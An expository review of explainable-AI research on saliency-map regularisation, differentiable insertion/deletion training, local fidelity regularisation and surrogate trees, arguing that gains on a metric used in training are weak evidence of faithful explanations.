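People often judge a saliency map by whether it highlights the object they would look at. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a regulariser that improves this also makes the maps more faithful. The saliency maps come from Grad-CAM, which multiplies each feature map by its average gradient, adds up the results, and sets negative values to zero. (Zhang and colleagues use the same average as a filter's weight in their gradient-based trees.) The regulariser rewards the network when the saliency map of a flipped or cropped image matches the original saliency map after the same flip or crop.

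Akter and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with and without the regulariser on 3,064 brain scans of three types of tumour, from 233 patients. Both versions used the same five splits of the data. Each patient's scans were kept together, so that a network could not score well by recognising a patient from its training data. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the training didn't use these outlines.

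Three of the measures in the table test faithfulness. Insertion starts with a baseline image and restores pixels in order of their heatmap rank, highest first, while recording the class probability. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and region removal removes whole patches instead. The figures are means and standard deviations over the five splits.

| Measure | Better if | Ordinary | Regularised |
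|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | higher | 93.6 ± 1.9 | 94.9 ± 1.6 |
| Heatmap's peak is in the tumour (%) | higher | 27.2 ± 3.8 | 36.0 ± 4.0 |
| Share of heatmap in the tumour (%) | higher | 11.2 ± 1.6 | 18.0 ± 2.7 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal | higher | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but one measure of faithfulness improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes were smaller than the variation between splits. Akter and colleagues used only one dataset and one random seed, so a real change in faithfulness could have gone unnoticed. They also didn't measure how consistent the heatmaps became under flips and crops, which the regulariser directly rewards.

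The results for pituitary tumours show why a heatmap's location is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Both networks identified these tumours with over 94% accuracy, but the heatmap's peak was in the tumour in only 7% of cases for the ordinary network and 13% for the regularised one. Earlier research had shown that tumour types in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the scan, partly because of how its creators selected the slices. If a network uses those parts, a heatmap centred on the tumour describes the network less accurately, even though it looks more sensible to a doctor.

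### Training on the test itself

The insertion and deletion metrics can also go into the training loss. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, make them differentiable so that they work with gradient descent. Normally a pixel is either among the *s* most important or not, so a small change in its importance usually has no effect on the score. In the differentiable version, a pixel with importance φ keeps a share σ(*T*(φ − *t*)) of its value, and a background value makes up the rest. The threshold *t* is halfway between the *s*-th and the next highest importance, and *T* controls how sharply the share changes around *t*. The loss is lower when the class probability is high with only the important pixels visible and falls sharply when they are hidden.

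They fine-tuned ResNet-18 on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Both scores improved for 57.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images explained with Grad-CAM, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 38.7% with a version of ExpO's linear penalty adapted to images. Training for one kind of agreement therefore did little to improve the other. Accuracy was similar to ordinary fine-tuning when the scores covered the top 50% of pixels and the settings favoured accuracy, but lower when the scores covered the top 30%.

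After such training, a good insertion score is weaker evidence that the heatmap explains how the network handles ordinary photographs. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 when shown a photograph of a dog, but only 0.5 when half the pixels are hidden. Training on partly hidden photographs might raise the second figure to 0.9 without changing the heatmap. The insertion score would improve because the network had learned to classify incomplete photographs. Yoshikawa and Iwata acknowledge that their method resembles training on randomly masked images. They consider this an advantage, and it may be one, because masked images are otherwise unfamiliar to the network. They also used the two scores to choose the training settings and decide when to stop.

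In one test, which was not part of the loss, they hid four random regions at a time and checked how well the regions' importance predicted the fall in the class probability. The predictions improved on both datasets, which is stronger evidence than the insertion and deletion scores. But this test also hides parts of the image, so training on masked photographs could have improved its results too.

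The wider problem, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. Choosing the highest scores then favours large discrepancies as well as real progress. This does little harm if the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, but if extreme discrepancies are common enough, the very highest scores can come with worse results on the goal. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), one training method for language models improved the faithfulness metric it targeted in 29 of 30 set-ups, but the gains did not consistently extend to a different kind of metric.

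### Exact predictions from wrong weights

A network can also produce its own explanation. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks Using Local Fidelity Regularization*, study networks for tabular data that generate a new set of weights for each input and use them to make the prediction:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₀(*x*) + Σ *w*ⱼ(*x*) *x*ⱼ

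The explanation always gives exactly the network's prediction, but its weights can still be wrong. Suppose the correct function is *x*₁ + 3*x*₂. At the point (2, 4), its value is 14, and many sets of weights produce that number:

| Weights for *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Prediction | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (correct) | 14 | 4 |
| 7 and 0 | 14 | 7 |
| 0 and 3.5 | 14 | 3.5 |

Hammer and colleagues warn that an L1 penalty, which the original design uses to keep explanations short, pushes the network towards such wrong answers. They illustrate this with the weights 7 and 0, but the penalty is lower for the correct weights. It is lower still for 0 and 3.5, which imply that the first feature has no effect.

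In general, the explanation with the lowest penalty puts all the weight on the feature with the largest absolute value, or on the constant *w*₀ if every feature is between −1 and 1. One of their experiments matches the second case. At the point (−0.10, −0.33), the correct weights were 0.667 and 0.905, but the network gave −0.005 and 0.009 and relied almost entirely on the constant. Its predictions were still close to the best possible on the test data.

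Their remedy, local fidelity regularisation, checks whether the weights also work nearby. It creates *K* artificial points *x̃*ₖ between the input and similar training examples, and adds this penalty:

(1/*K*) Σ (*f*(*x̃*ₖ) − [*w*₀(*x*) + Σ *w*ⱼ(*x*) *x̃*ₖⱼ])²

The weights 0 and 3.5 from the point (2, 4) still predict 14 at (3, 4), where an accurate network predicts 15, so (3, 4) adds 1 to the sum. The correct weights add nothing. With the new penalty, the network in the experiment gave weights of 0.656 and 0.913, and its test error was almost unchanged.

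Hammer and colleagues also used synthetic benchmarks with known answers. On the hardest benchmark, whose target changes in steps, the error in the size of the weights fell from 3.95 to 0.13. A more general faithfulness score went from 0.76 to 0.72, a difference within the margin of error. Here too, the clearest gain was on the measure closest to the penalty. On seven real datasets, average AUC rose from 0.808 to 0.818, though it fell on two.

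The L1-orthogonal regularisation of Schaaf and colleagues penalises the network's weights, not the weights in an explanation, so these results are not evidence against it.

### From local explanations to one global tree

Better local explanations don't imply that a single tree will fit the whole network. A network may be easy to describe near every input and still need an enormous tree overall, just as a sine wave is almost straight over any short stretch but not over its full length. On Tox21, Lee and colleagues needed a separate tree for each neighbourhood. A single tree trained on the true labels had an AUC of 0.617, far below the network's.

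Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025), in *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, train a network together with one global surrogate. At each step, they compute one gradient for the network's prediction error and another for its mismatch with the surrogate, then take the weighted average with the smallest length. If the gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the average is (0.4, 0.8). A small step in the opposite direction reduces both errors. They report that the mismatch was more than 99% lower than with other training methods, with a loss of less than 3 percentage points in accuracy. But their surrogate was linear, so a network it matched so closely had probably become almost linear too. They mention a soft decision tree as another option but don't test one.

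The alternating method of Lee and colleagues could in principle train a convolutional image classifier with a single surrogate tree, but none of these experiments tried it. Images would add a difficulty, because a tree over filters takes its inputs from the network being trained, while a molecule's substructures are fixed. Training could therefore reduce the mismatch by turning a few filters into class detectors, as the sparsity loss may have done. Inputs that the network can't alter, such as objects people have marked in the photographs, would prevent this.

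The experiments on heatmaps and tabular data also suggest how to evaluate such a tree. If its fidelity is part of the loss, training is expected to make it high, so high fidelity gives little evidence about the tree's reasons. Swapping feature maps between images would be a better test, as long as researchers don't also use it to train the network or choose its settings.
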